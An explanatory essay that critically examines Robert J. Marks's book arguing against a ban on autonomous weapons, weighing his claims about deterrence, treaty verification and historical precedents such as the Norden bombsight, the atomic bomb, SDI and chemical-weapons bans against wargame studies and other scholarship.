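# Robert J. Marks's "The Case for Killer Robots" and the argument against banning autonomous weapons

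## What did Marks argue, and whom was he answering?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without any further human decision once someone has activated it. Diplomats, soldiers, engineers and human rights groups have argued for more than a decade over whether states should ban such weapons. The American electrical engineer Robert J. Marks argues against a ban in his 64-page book *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020). He holds that hostile powers will build these weapons regardless of any treaty, so the United States must build them too.

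### The book and its author

The Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, published the book in January 2020 as a position paper of its Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which Marks directs. Mind Matters, the Center's news site, listed it in a *Book at a Glance* notice as a free download, a one-dollar Kindle edition and a $6.95 paperback. According to an endnote, Baylor University, where Marks is a professor, has neither reviewed nor approved the text.

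The book has an introduction on the ban movement and five short chapters: why lethal AI is necessary, what AI can and cannot do, whether such weapons are immoral, how to manage them, and how to live with them. Much of the wording predates the book; Marks had already published the atomic bomb passage, the defence of Ronald Reagan's missile shield and the closing criticism of Neville Chamberlain in *Slaughterbots*, a September 2018 essay in Mind Matters. In that essay he also gave a religious reason for doubting treaties. He wrote that a ban might work if everyone followed the Golden Rule, but that humanity is fallen and "there will always be evil humans around." In the book he replaces this with a call for "a realistic assessment of human nature."

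Marks knows the technology as a researcher. He edited a leading journal on neural networks (programs that learn from examples) in the 1990s, co-wrote a textbook on them, and has published research on swarms, in which many simple agents produce complex group behaviour. He discloses that his funders include the Army Research Lab, the Office of Naval Research, Raytheon and Boeing, and that he was then working on smart radar for the Department of Defense. He therefore has a stake in the research programme he defends, which has funded some of his own work, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

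The Center's mission statement commits it to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism," the belief that human beings have capacities no machine can share. Marks writes that AI will never be creative or understand anything, and he calls the idea that it will outgrow its makers "modern alchemy." He therefore sets aside the fear of machines escaping control and attributes whatever a weapon does to some person. The belief in human exceptionalism supports his view of responsibility but isn't needed for his claims about rivals and deterrence.

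### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Marks's simplest example of an autonomous weapon is the land mine. Someone buries it, a pressure sensor sets it off, and nobody decides at that moment whether it should explode. Marks accepts that this makes the mine autonomous, though it is crude and its users can easily predict what it will do.

In an August 2020 ITIF podcast, *The Case for Killer Robots, With Robert Marks*, Marks described the Harpy, an Israeli missile that can circle over a chosen area without human guidance until a radar beam hits it, then follow the beam to its source and destroy the radar station. People choose the area and the kind of target, but the missile's software selects the individual target and the time of the attack.

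In a semiautonomous weapon, by contrast, software does some of the work, but a human decides on the attack. Specialists call this having a human in the loop. One of Marks's examples is a missile that an operator steers through an onboard camera. The line between the two categories can be unclear. The crew of Aegis, for example, the American system that tracks threats to warships and guides weapons against them, can set it to work with more or less human control. Marks asks what to call an autonomous machine if an observer keeps a finger over its self-destruct button, and answers, "It depends on your dictionary." Scoop's *'Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant'* (2025) noted that there was still no internationally accepted definition of autonomous weapons.

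The vagueness affects Marks's case because his preferred term is so broad. By "lethal AI," or "killer robots," he means any autonomous *or semiautonomous* weapon that uses computer processing to kill. The people he was answering mostly object to machines that kill without human control. A good argument for computer-aided aiming therefore supports lethal AI in his sense without answering their objection. One of his examples of how easily anyone can build such weapons is a Connecticut teenager who mounted a gun on a small drone in 2015. This example has the same problem, because the teenager fired the gun by remote control.

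### The movement for a ban

By 2020 the call for a ban had a good deal of support. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch, had been pressing for a treaty since 2013. Marks counts 28 governments in favour, using the Campaign's list of November 2018; the Center's notice for the book put the figure at 30. He also mentions an open letter signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than a thousand AI researchers, and a pledge by hundreds of technology companies to take no part in developing such weapons.

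The diplomacy took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A group of government experts had been meeting under the treaty to discuss autonomous weapons. Foulkes (2026) reported in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that such talks were still going on in November 2026, with the United States, Russia and Israel resisting binding rules.

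The most prominent supporter of a ban was António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. Marks quotes a speech that Guterres gave to a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2018, which the UN published as *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*. In it, Guterres said that international law should ban such machines. Marks does not quote what Guterres said a few sentences later, that technology moves so fast that by the time states have negotiated and ratified a convention, "everything is already very different." Guterres proposed codes of conduct and other looser arrangements alongside treaties. He was talking about new technology in general, but a sceptic of arms treaties could have used the concession.

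Marks gives most of his attention to "Slaughterbots," a short film from November 2017. It shows drones about the size of a biscuit that recognise a face in a crowd, fly up to it and fire an explosive charge into the skull. At the end, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks viewers to join the fight against autonomous weapons. Russell said in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, had paid for the film (Crowder 2017).

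For his reply Marks relies on Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the American policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre attacked the film the following month in an op-ed, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the technology plausible and the story around it "a bunch of malarkey." The plot, he said, needs four assumptions:

- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
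- no defence against them works;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

Scharre said these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful." Armed forces were already working on ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

These are fair points against the film, but they support Marks's case less than he seems to think, because a ban could be a good idea even if the film is a bad argument for it. They are also in tension with his thesis that lethal AI cannot be banned at all. If governments can keep military-grade drones away from terrorists, then controls on weapons of this kind work at least some of the time. Marks does quote Scharre's other observation, that nobody can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. The two statements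 are compatible, and together they suggest that crude weapons will spread while sophisticated ones can be held back, which is a more hopeful view than Marks's.

Scharre was more tentative than a reader of Marks's book would gather. After the film's defenders answered him point by point, he wrote a response, excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), in which he said that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about how the world will react. He thought the dispute had as much to do with politics and sociology as with engineering. He also pointed to two attacks from the preceding weeks, one with 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker, and he expected more. Marks does not mention this response. He also has worries about swarms, which he told the ITIF podcast were "really scary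 stuff" because a swarm can lose many of its drones and go on fighting.

Marks says little about the arguments that advocates of a ban make at length. He cites the Human Rights Watch researcher Bonnie Docherty once, for an alarming headline. When he discusses morality, he responds to Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for identifying objects in images, and Microsoft employees who objected to supplying the Army with augmented-reality headsets. He argues that such tools help soldiers tell real threats from false ones and so spare civilians. This is somewhat persuasive as a reply to those employees, but neither product is an autonomous weapon.

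### The argument in five steps

Marks does not number his premises. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. Rivals will build lethal AI. This is partly fact and partly prediction. Marks quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that the leading nation in AI "will be the ruler of the world," and notes that Iran ranked eighth for high-impact papers on the subject. Both show an interest in AI at large, and it takes a forecast to get from there to weapons. For his flat statement that China is developing killer robots he gives no source, in a chapter with 21 endnotes.

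2. Treaties will not stop them. This is a prediction, and Marks makes it without hedging. Bad rulers break their word, so that treaties are "only of use among the honorable." On the podcast he added a practical reason: AI is cheap and needs nothing like enriched uranium, so inspectors would have little to look for. This seems the stronger ground, since it would trouble even governments that meant to comply.

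3. Superior weapons deter attacks and shorten wars. As a claim about the past this is factual, and Marks supports it with cases from the Second World War and the Cold War. That lethal AI will have the same effect is a prediction. He thinks an arms race might end in a standoff like the nuclear one, "at least for a time."

4. The morality of a weapon lies with the people who design and use it. This is a moral claim. AI, in Marks's comparison, "has no more resident ethics than a toaster." Killing can be justified in a just war, and a more accurate weapon can make it less indiscriminate. In the book he holds the programmer and the user responsible, and on the podcast he added whoever tests the system.

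5. America must therefore build lethal AI, and keep humans supervising it where possible. This is the practical conclusion. "Where possible" leaves room for full autonomy when an attack comes too fast for human reactions or an enemy cuts the communications link.

Marks's conclusion also depends on the premise that the United States will use these weapons justly, or at least more justly than its rivals would. He mostly takes this for granted. A Chinese or Iranian engineer could accept everything he says about rivals, treaties and deterrence and conclude that their own country must build lethal AI. Marks would probably not deny this, since by his account those countries are already building it.

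The toaster comparison also supports Marks's case less than he wants. In 2019 Guterres welcomed a statement by the Geneva experts that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines," according to UN News' *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN chief* (2019), so he and Marks agree on that point. They disagree about whether people may hand a machine the decision to kill, and someone who puts all the responsibility on people can still answer no. When one of the podcast's hosts read Marks the phrase "morally repugnant," he replied that many would call war itself repugnant, that war is unavoidable, and that fighting evil in a just war is necessary. His reply is a defense of fighting in general and includes no specific reason to allow autonomous weapons.

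### Reception

The book carries two endorsements. Donald Wunsch, a computer engineer at Missouri University of Science and Technology, called it succinct and well reasoned. Jay Richards, of the business school at the Catholic University of America, went further and wrote that there is "a moral obligation to develop lethal AI." According to a listing in Mind Matters (2020), Marks promoted the book on talk radio in Oregon, Iowa and Washington State. In March 2020 he was in Washington, D.C., to brief the offices of Senators John Cornyn and Ted Cruz, a White House technology official and two conservative think tanks on AI and electronic warfare.

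The fullest public discussion of the book is a podcast by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid technological development. The discussion was friendly, and nobody on the programme argued for a ban. ITIF's president, Rob Atkinson, said he had "really, really enjoyed" the book and called the other side "Neo-Luddite." He told Marks that he too thought Guterres was wrong, then asked him to explain why.

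Marks repeated the argument in an interview that Mind Matters (2022) republished, in which he spoke of the "foolishness in not developing everything that we can technologically." A year later, Carpenter (2023) quoted him in the *Fortune* article *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*, which was mainly about police robots that an officer controls remotely. Marks compared the dispute over these robots to the one over the Second Amendment and predicted that conservative towns would accept armed robots more readily than liberal ones.

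No critical review that names the book has been found, nor has any statement by Marks on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. In a January 2026 letter to a society of the engineers' association IEEE, Marks (2026) still listed his posts as professor at Baylor and director of the Bradley Center. The recent talks he lists there are mostly about what human minds can do and computers cannot, and the last title to mention the military dates from November 2021.

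## Do advanced weapons prevent wars and save lives?

Marks claims that superior weapons shorten wars and that they deter attacks, and these two claims require different evidence. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose or suffer too much harm, matters more to him. He writes that the highest purpose of lethal AI is to prevent war, quotes Theodore Roosevelt's advice to speak softly and carry a big stick, and adds that a country should let its adversaries know about the stick.

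Marks put the idea most briefly in an op-ed that Mind Matters excerpted in January 2020: "No one wants to get into a fight they know they will lose." Few people would dispute this, but it applies only to those who know they will lose. Governments do start wars that they go on to lose, often because they expected to win. According to the official American survey of the air war, reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987), by September 1941 Hitler was so sure of victory over the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in arms production. He had misjudged Soviet strength, so it did not deter him.

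Marks offers as evidence three technologies from the Second World War and one from the Cold War. The three wartime technologies were secret, so they can't have deterred anybody from starting the war, though they may have helped to win it.

### The Norden bombsight

The Norden bombsight was an analog computer used in American bombers. The bombardier entered the airspeed, altitude and wind, and the device calculated the aiming point and steered the aircraft through the autopilot. Marks calls it top-secret AI and writes that it dropped bombs more accurately than a human could, "thus reducing unintended civilian casualties." He concedes that its accuracy is debated but does not discuss the debate further.

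The Norden bombsight performed poorly in combat. Only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, the official survey's generous standard for a hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 16 percent for 1943, with an average error of 1,200 feet. In October of that year, more than 250 bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt. According to the National Museum of the USAF's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*, one bomb in ten landed within 500 feet of its target, and the attackers lost 60 bombers and 600 airmen.

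Accuracy improved during the war. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* puts the share of bombs landing within 1,000 feet at under 15 percent in October 1942 and over 60 percent two years later, and the survey's best month, February 1945, reached 70 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20 percent, since most of the bombs fell late in the war, but the higher ones may leave out raids through cloud. The bombardier's account credits much of the gain to analysts who studied how crews were bombing, so better equipment explains only part of it.

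According to the survey, the bombsight did much worse in Europe than on the practice range because cloud and smoke hid the targets, anti-aircraft fire cut short the bombing run, and enemy fighters forced the bombers into tight formations. Bombs therefore fell in a wide pattern, and those that missed landed on neighbouring plants, in fields or in built-up areas. Marks warns elsewhere in his book that an enemy will try to disrupt the conditions an AI system was trained to work in. The Norden's record in Europe illustrates that warning well, but it is poor evidence that technology spares civilians.

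### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

Marks next cites the machine that Alan Turing and his colleagues used to break the German Enigma cipher. He writes that their work "is said to have shortened the war and saved numerous lives." Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought it had shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can check this figure, but few historians doubt the work mattered a great deal.

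Britain's codebreaking machine is an odd example to use in arguing for lethal AI. It gave commanders information, and they decided how to use it. The machine didn't choose targets or kill anyone, so few supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would object to it. It also worked only as long as the Germans didn't know about it. If Britain had advertised its codebreaking to deter Germany, Germany would have changed its ciphers.

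### The atomic bomb

Marks credits the atomic bomb with saving thousands of Allied soldiers, among them his uncle Junior McHenry, a paratrooper who was due to jump into Japan with 24 pounds of explosives attached to each leg. He puts the dead at about 146,000 in Hiroshima and 80,000 in Nagasaki, figures at the high end of the usual estimates. He compares these deaths with the historian Philip Jenkins's estimate that about ten million people, most of them Japanese and Chinese, would have died without the bomb. Jenkins thought the planned American landing on Kyushu would have been a catastrophe because the Japanese knew where and when it was coming.

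The number of lives the bomb saved depends on how long the war would otherwise have lasted. In 1946 the American bombing survey's report on the Pacific concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945, when the Kyushu landing was due, even without the bomb or a Soviet attack. If that is right, there would have been no invasion and Jenkins's figure is far too high. Later historians have doubted that the survey's interviews with Japanese leaders justified so much confidence.

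Historians also dispute what made Japan surrender. Marks overstates the speed of the surrender when he writes that the bomb "convinced Imperial Japan to immediately surrender." The emperor announced the surrender on August 15, nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had declared war on August 8 and invaded Manchuria early the next day, hours before the Nagasaki bomb. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack mattered more than the bombs, because Japan's leaders had been hoping that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. Other historians, such as Richard Frank, still think the bomb mattered more. The effects of the bombs and the Soviet attack are hard to separate because they came so close together.

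Even if Marks is right about 1945, that case is a weak guide to lethal AI. Only the United States had the bomb then, and Japan had no way to counter it. Marks expects America's rivals to have lethal AI too, so a closer comparison is the period after 1949, when the Soviet Union also had the bomb.

Marks asks what would have happened if protesters had stopped the American atomic bomb project and Germany had built a bomb first. By 1942, the German army had given up hope of having one in time for the war. The Americans couldn't be sure of that, so it was reasonable for them to continue. But Marks takes for granted what rivals are building, and in his own example the rival's programme was much smaller than people feared.

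### Reagan's missile shield

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars," is Marks's only detailed example of a weapon working through fear. The plan, which Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, was to shoot down nuclear missiles with weapons based partly in space. Marks held a related Navy research grant in 1988 and recalls that colleagues at the University of Washington were unhappy with him for taking part. By his account, the programme "seriously scared the Soviets" and brought Mikhail Gorbachev to the 1986 summit in Reykjavík with large concessions. He adds that Moscow expected to go bankrupt trying to match American defence spending, and that SDI was therefore instrumental in the Soviet collapse.

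Gorbachev did want to stop SDI, but the rest of the account fits less well with the Soviet documents that Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examined in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017). Podvig found that the programme worried Soviet leaders but was not decisive in moving arms control forward, and that it made the negotiations harder. Soviet planners soon saw that they didn't need to copy the shield, and put their effort into better missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat it. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the two countries signed it in December.

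Marks himself says that Reykjavík ended without a deal because Reagan would not give up SDI. Reagan and Gorbachev had been discussing abolishing nuclear weapons. Someone who took those talks seriously could use the same story to argue that a weapons programme hindered peace.

The United States never deployed the shield, so any fear it caused came from what people thought it might do. This also applies to AI. A RAND paper on AI and nuclear war warned that the "perceived potential" of new systems can affect deterrence whether or not the systems exist. But the Soviets responded to the shield, which existed mostly on paper, by improving their own missiles, and Marks does not want China to respond that way.

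### From these cases to autonomous weapons

Marks moves very quickly from old weapons to new ones. In *Stark Lessons from the 75th Anniversary of the Atomic Bomb*, Marks (2020) observed that technology such as the atomic bomb gives aggressors pause and concluded that the United States must therefore develop lethal AI. But weapons differ a good deal in how well they deter. To be deterred, an opponent has to see the weapon or at least believe it exists, know who would use it, and have time to back down.

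Nuclear weapons meet these conditions fairly well. Other countries can detect nuclear tests, only a few states have the bomb, and both leaders had nearly two weeks to think during the Cuban missile crisis. Autonomous weapons may meet all of these conditions poorly. A drone's autonomy comes mostly from software, which a satellite can't photograph. Cheap drones built from widely available parts may give little sign of who sent them. And if machines on both sides react in milliseconds, which is one of Marks's reasons for letting them act alone, a skirmish can grow before any leader has made a decision.

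Fear also has to affect the leaders who decide whether to keep fighting. The bombing survey found that the Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to vote. The enemies Marks considers likely are also dictatorships, where the public's fear may not change the government's decisions.

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) uses an imagined naval blockade to examine the problem of visibility. The defender has set uncrewed weapons to attack anything that comes too close and has tried to warn an approaching enemy. The outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the enemy has understood the warning.

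| | Warning gets across | Warning does not get across |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons are predictable** | "Tripwire deterrence": both sides know where the line is | "Single-side uncertainty": the enemy may cross a line that is real |
| **Weapons are unpredictable** | "Tripwire bluff": holds until the enemy finds out | "Brinkmanship deterrence": neither side knows what the weapons will do |

Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable of these arrangements, so his framework leaves room for autonomous weapons that deter. To set up a tripwire, a country has to test its weapons where rivals can watch. Armed forces are reluctant to do this because a rival that learns how a system works can look for ways to beat it. Marks wants adversaries to know about the big stick and expects them to study American AI for weaknesses, but he doesn't discuss how much to show them.

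### Wargames and stability

Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues tested the effect of speed in a wargame for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Wong described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the strongest power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring much. Instead the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong said it "was a different game after that."

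In one exploratory game, players switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. This single game shows that such escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is, and the researchers called for more games with other scenarios.

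They also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, which is another problem for Marks's argument. Sacks describes an older theory in which troops stationed abroad act as a pane of glass that an attacker has to break. His example is the American brigade sent to West Berlin in 1961. An attack on it would have killed Americans and so brought the United States into the war, whereas losing some drones commits a government to much less. Marks told the ITIF podcast that AI will help keep soldiers out of harm's way. That is a real benefit, but it may weaken deterrence. The RAND players did not necessarily read a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment, so the effect could be small.

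Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made the general case against autonomous weapons on these grounds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They pictured two swarms facing each other at close range, each programmed to react at once to an attack. Neither side could test how the two programs would interact, because neither would show the other its code. They compared such an interaction to stock-market "flash crashes," in which trading programs set each other off. Each side would also have a reason to strike early, before it lost its swarm.

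The best counterevidence comes from *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In early 2023, researchers ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying how much AI a rival great power had. The differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This should calm some fears about AI and crises, but people made the decisions, so the games are little evidence of what two swarms would do to each other. The result doesn't support Marks's argument either, because the rival's AI apparently didn't make players more cautious.

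Recent work has not settled the question. Lonergan, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), thought there was "a great deal of hype" about AI transforming deterrence, a criticism that applies to both optimists and pessimists. League and Dawson, in *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), called for large, controlled wargames with AI players to "move beyond anecdote." Researchers still did not know why AI models escalated in such games.

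Automatic defences give Marks's side a good reply. A country that fears losing its forces in a surprise attack is tempted to shoot first. If its defences can stop most of the incoming missiles, it can wait, and the attacker has less to gain from surprise. Marks quotes Paul Scharre as saying that more than thirty countries already have supervised defensive weapons of this kind. A ship's gun that only shoots down missiles probably does make a crisis safer.

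The reply works less well for weapons that can also attack. Sacks draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that a country can arm itself without frightening others only if they can tell its defensive weapons from its offensive ones. Marks describes a drone swarm that a human can switch from defence to offence, so a rival watching it would have to assume it might be used to attack.

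Rules for how uncrewed craft operate are a practical option between a ban and no regulation. After a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, experts concluded that the United States should lead in writing such rules for the Pacific, so that a collision doesn't turn into a crisis. Breaking Defense reported that both the United States and China were planning to send large numbers of uncrewed craft there.

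### Precision and civilian deaths

Marks also argues that AI can save lives once a war has begun, because it allows more careful targeting. He contrasts this with the bombing of Dresden, which started a 1,600-acre firestorm and killed more than 20,000 people. Long-range missiles, he writes, can now strike with "pinpoint accuracy." He is right that accuracy has improved. The National Museum of the USAF puts the error of modern guided weapons at a few feet, so that one aircraft can do more than hundreds of Second World War bombers could. An air force can now destroy a factory without wrecking the streets around it.

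Dresden is the wrong contrast, though, because better aim would not have saved people whom the commanders meant to bomb. The city burned in February 1945, the same month American bombing accuracy reached its wartime peak. British bombers set fire to the city centre because they were aiming at it. The Allied directive of January 1943 had named the morale of the German people as a target, alongside German industry.

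Most of the accuracy Marks praises comes from weapons that fly to a target chosen by a person. An autonomous weapon also has to choose the target, and it can choose the wrong building and still hit it accurately. Even Carol Kuntz, who wants the Pentagon to use AI for deterrence, warned in a report that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished that AI is "vulnerable to errors, even in domains where it has long been used."

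Sacks points out that governments may find it easier to start or widen a war when fewer of their own soldiers will die in it. Even if each attack killed fewer bystanders, more attacks could raise the total number killed. Marks compares one strike with another and doesn't consider this possibility.

### Countermeasures and the hope of a standoff

Marks disagrees with people who think killer robots would be unstoppable, arguing that every weapon meets a countermeasure. Militaries developed radar to detect aeroplanes, then stealth to evade radar. He applies this argument to drone swarms, the weapon that worries him most. Alexander the Great beat swarms of mounted archers by driving them against a mountainside or the sea, where they had no room to manoeuvre. Marks thinks the same method would work on drones, which seems optimistic because drones can fly over a mountain.

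By 2022 Marks had a better answer to drone swarms. He said in the Mind Matters interview that a laser picking off drones one at a time would be too slow to stop a swarm of a thousand, but that he had since heard of a Russian cannon that fires an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy strong enough to burn out electronics. He compared its effect to spraying gnats with bug spray and said he now felt "a lot better."

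Using a pulse against a drone swarm is sensible because it can hit many drones at once. But the cannon Marks praised belongs to Russia. If it works as he describes, it would also bring down an American swarm, and Russia would have little reason to fear one. Marks hoped the United States was working on something similar. He expects this contest of weapons and countermeasures to go on forever.

If every weapon meets a countermeasure, it is hard to see how lethal AI could produce the standoff Marks hopes for, modeled on mutually assured destruction. During the Cold War, as *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) explains, each superpower knew that any attack would bring devastating retaliation, so neither had much to gain from one. This works only if neither side can block the retaliation. A new countermeasure can tip the balance. The side that finds it may be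 tempted to attack while its advantage lasts, and the other may be tempted to attack before the advantage arrives. Marks allows that the standoff might not last, but he doesn't say what would happen afterwards.

His defence of SDI has the same difficulty. A shield that stopped nuclear missiles would have freed one side from the fear of retaliation that is supposed to keep the peace. The book's closest thing to a secure deterrent is a fleet of nuclear-armed robot submarines, almost impossible to detect, that wait in deep water for a signal to surface and fire. Such a fleet could survive a first strike and hit back, but the deterrence would come from its nuclear warheads. Marks imagines the fleet in enemy hands and suggests sending other robot submarines to hunt it down.

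## Would a ban restrain only the countries that obey it?

Even if lethal AI deterred nobody, Marks could still be right that banning it is pointless. He argues that China, Russia and Iran want these weapons, that anyone can buy the parts, and that inspectors could not catch violators. If so, a ban would disarm only the countries that obey it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* likewise argues that a ban would make it harder for "law-abiding nations" to defend themselves.

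Marks has not always stated the claim equally strongly. His Mind Matters op-ed *Iran Conflict Shows Why the US Needs Autonomous Lethal AI Weapons* (2020), published the same month as the book, allows that international laws and treaties "can help." In the last chapter of the book he writes that agreements "help but do not solve the challenge," and a page later that they are useful only among the honorable. In the 2022 interview in Mind Matters he said of treaties in general that "it isn't going to work." Few supporters of a ban expect perfect obedience, so unless Marks holds that treaties don't help at all, the argument is about how much they help and what the countries that comply give up.

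### Are rivals building these weapons?

Marks uses the Connecticut teenager's armed drone to show how easy such weapons are to make. In the 14-second video, a pistol strapped to the hovering drone fires four shots into the woods, according to Connecticut Public's *Video of Unmanned "Drone" Firing a Handgun in Connecticut Raises Legal Questions* (2015). Marks told the ITIF podcast that the drone cost $500. The example is good evidence that arming a remote-controlled drone is cheap, but it proves nothing about bans because Connecticut had no law specifically against arming a drone.

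Recent wars are much better evidence for the point about cost. Russia and Ukraine both rely heavily on cheap attack drones. According to IDSA's *The First AI War*, the LUCAS drone that the United States has used against Iran costs about $35,000, while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs more than $2.4 million. LUCAS can manoeuvre autonomously and in swarms. American engineers copied it from Iran's Shahed-136 drone.

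Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world is weaker evidence. He made it to Russian students in September 2017, and he also said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share what it learned. The remark shows that he thought AI was important, as most heads of government do.

Iran's eighth place for high-impact AI papers is even weaker evidence. In 2024 the head of Iran's AI council put the country 17th in AI science and between 70th and 90th in applications, according to ANA's *Iran Ranks 17th in World in Creating AI-Based Sciences* (2024). The two rankings may not measure the same thing. But Iran had designed a drone that the Pentagon thought worth copying despite its low rank in applications, so neither ranking is a good guide to weapons.

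Marks writes in the op-ed that China is "investing billions" in killer robots, again without a source. He could have made more of Chinese diplomacy. In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined them narrowly, as machines that nobody could switch off and that changed their own behaviour as they learned. Such a ban would have covered almost nothing that anyone was building.

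Marks's conclusion here is sounder than his evidence, and his opponents agree with it. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who appears in "Slaughterbots," writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that more than a dozen countries are developing advanced autonomous weapons. He takes this as a reason to pursue a ban quickly. Whether a ban would be futile depends instead on whether countries that are building a weapon will give it up if their rivals do too.

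### What could an inspector look for?

Marks told ITIF that the best anyone could hope for was a treaty based on Ronald Reagan's principle, "Trust, but verify." He then said of verifying AI weapons, "I don't think it can be done." A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure enriched uranium. But the difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code, which a government could install after an inspection.

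This is probably his best argument, and it holds for any treaty that tries to limit what software a country possesses. Checking how a country has *used* its weapons is more promising. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep tamper-proof records of each attack, including who ordered it. If someone alleged a violation, investigators could ask for the record of that attack without seeing the rest. This would let an honest government clear its name, and although a dishonest one could refuse to hand over the record, its refusal would be grounds for suspicion.

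A large programme would also be harder to keep secret than a small one. Marks insists that complex autonomous weapons need extensive testing in war games and field trials as well as simulations. An army that planned to depend on them would have to run these tests, train its officers and buy the weapons in bulk, and foreign intelligence services would have a fair chance of noticing. But a treaty could do very little to stop a government from hiding a modest capability or switching off human approval on the first day of a war.

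### How have earlier bans worked?

Marks himself raises the best-known precedent, the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield. He observes that the major powers have not used these weapons against each other since the First World War. Ban supporters cite the same record as proof that an imperfect treaty works. Marks discusses that record alongside mutually assured destruction, as if it were another standoff.

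Marks's argument fits the Second World War well. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas, but neither the United States nor Japan had ratified it. Germany and the Allies both held large stocks of gas and expected retaliation if they used it. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas. That is an exception to Marks's claim if China counts as a major power, and it suggests that fear of retaliation did more than law to prevent the use of gas.

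The United States and Russia later destroyed the stocks they had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, with the United States finishing in 2023. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain this, because a country relying on the threat of retaliation would have kept some weapons. Even Syria, which Marks cites as a country that cheated, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining the convention in 2013, though it kept some and went on gassing people.

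| | Verification | Violations | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical weapons** (use banned 1925, possession 1993) | Inspectors visit chemical plants and checked the destruction of declared stocks | Iraq in the 1980s; Syria | Limited against troops with masks, high against unprotected people |
| **Blinding lasers** (1995) | None | No confirmed use in battle | Low; armies may still use lasers to measure range and guide bombs |
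| **Anti-personnel mines** (1997) | Members report on themselves | Some alleged use by members; Russia, which never joined, has laid them widely in Ukraine | High for a country defending a long land border |

The blinding laser ban has held without any inspectors, so a treaty can succeed without verification. But armies gave up little by accepting it. Mines are more useful to them, and the mine ban's record is closer to what Marks would predict. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided after Russia invaded Ukraine that the ban had become too great a risk, and they left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26. Russia had never joined. Still, the five states left openly, following the treaty's withdrawal procedure, and the ban had done a lot of good by then.

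Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, used these precedents in a 2015 reply in The Conversation to the philosopher Jai Galliott, who had called UN bans virtually useless. Walsh wrote that countries that had joined the mine ban had destroyed 46 million mines. He said China and the United States had developed blinding lasers before the ban, and nobody was using them on any battlefield. He added that stigma had still limited the weapons' use where governments had broken or refused to join a ban, as with chemical weapons and cluster munitions.

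Walsh was too generous in listing the ban on biological weapons among the UN's great successes. The Soviet Union joined the ban in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors. Marks doesn't mention this case, though it fits his argument better than anything he cites, because a major power signed the treaty, cheated for years and faced few consequences.

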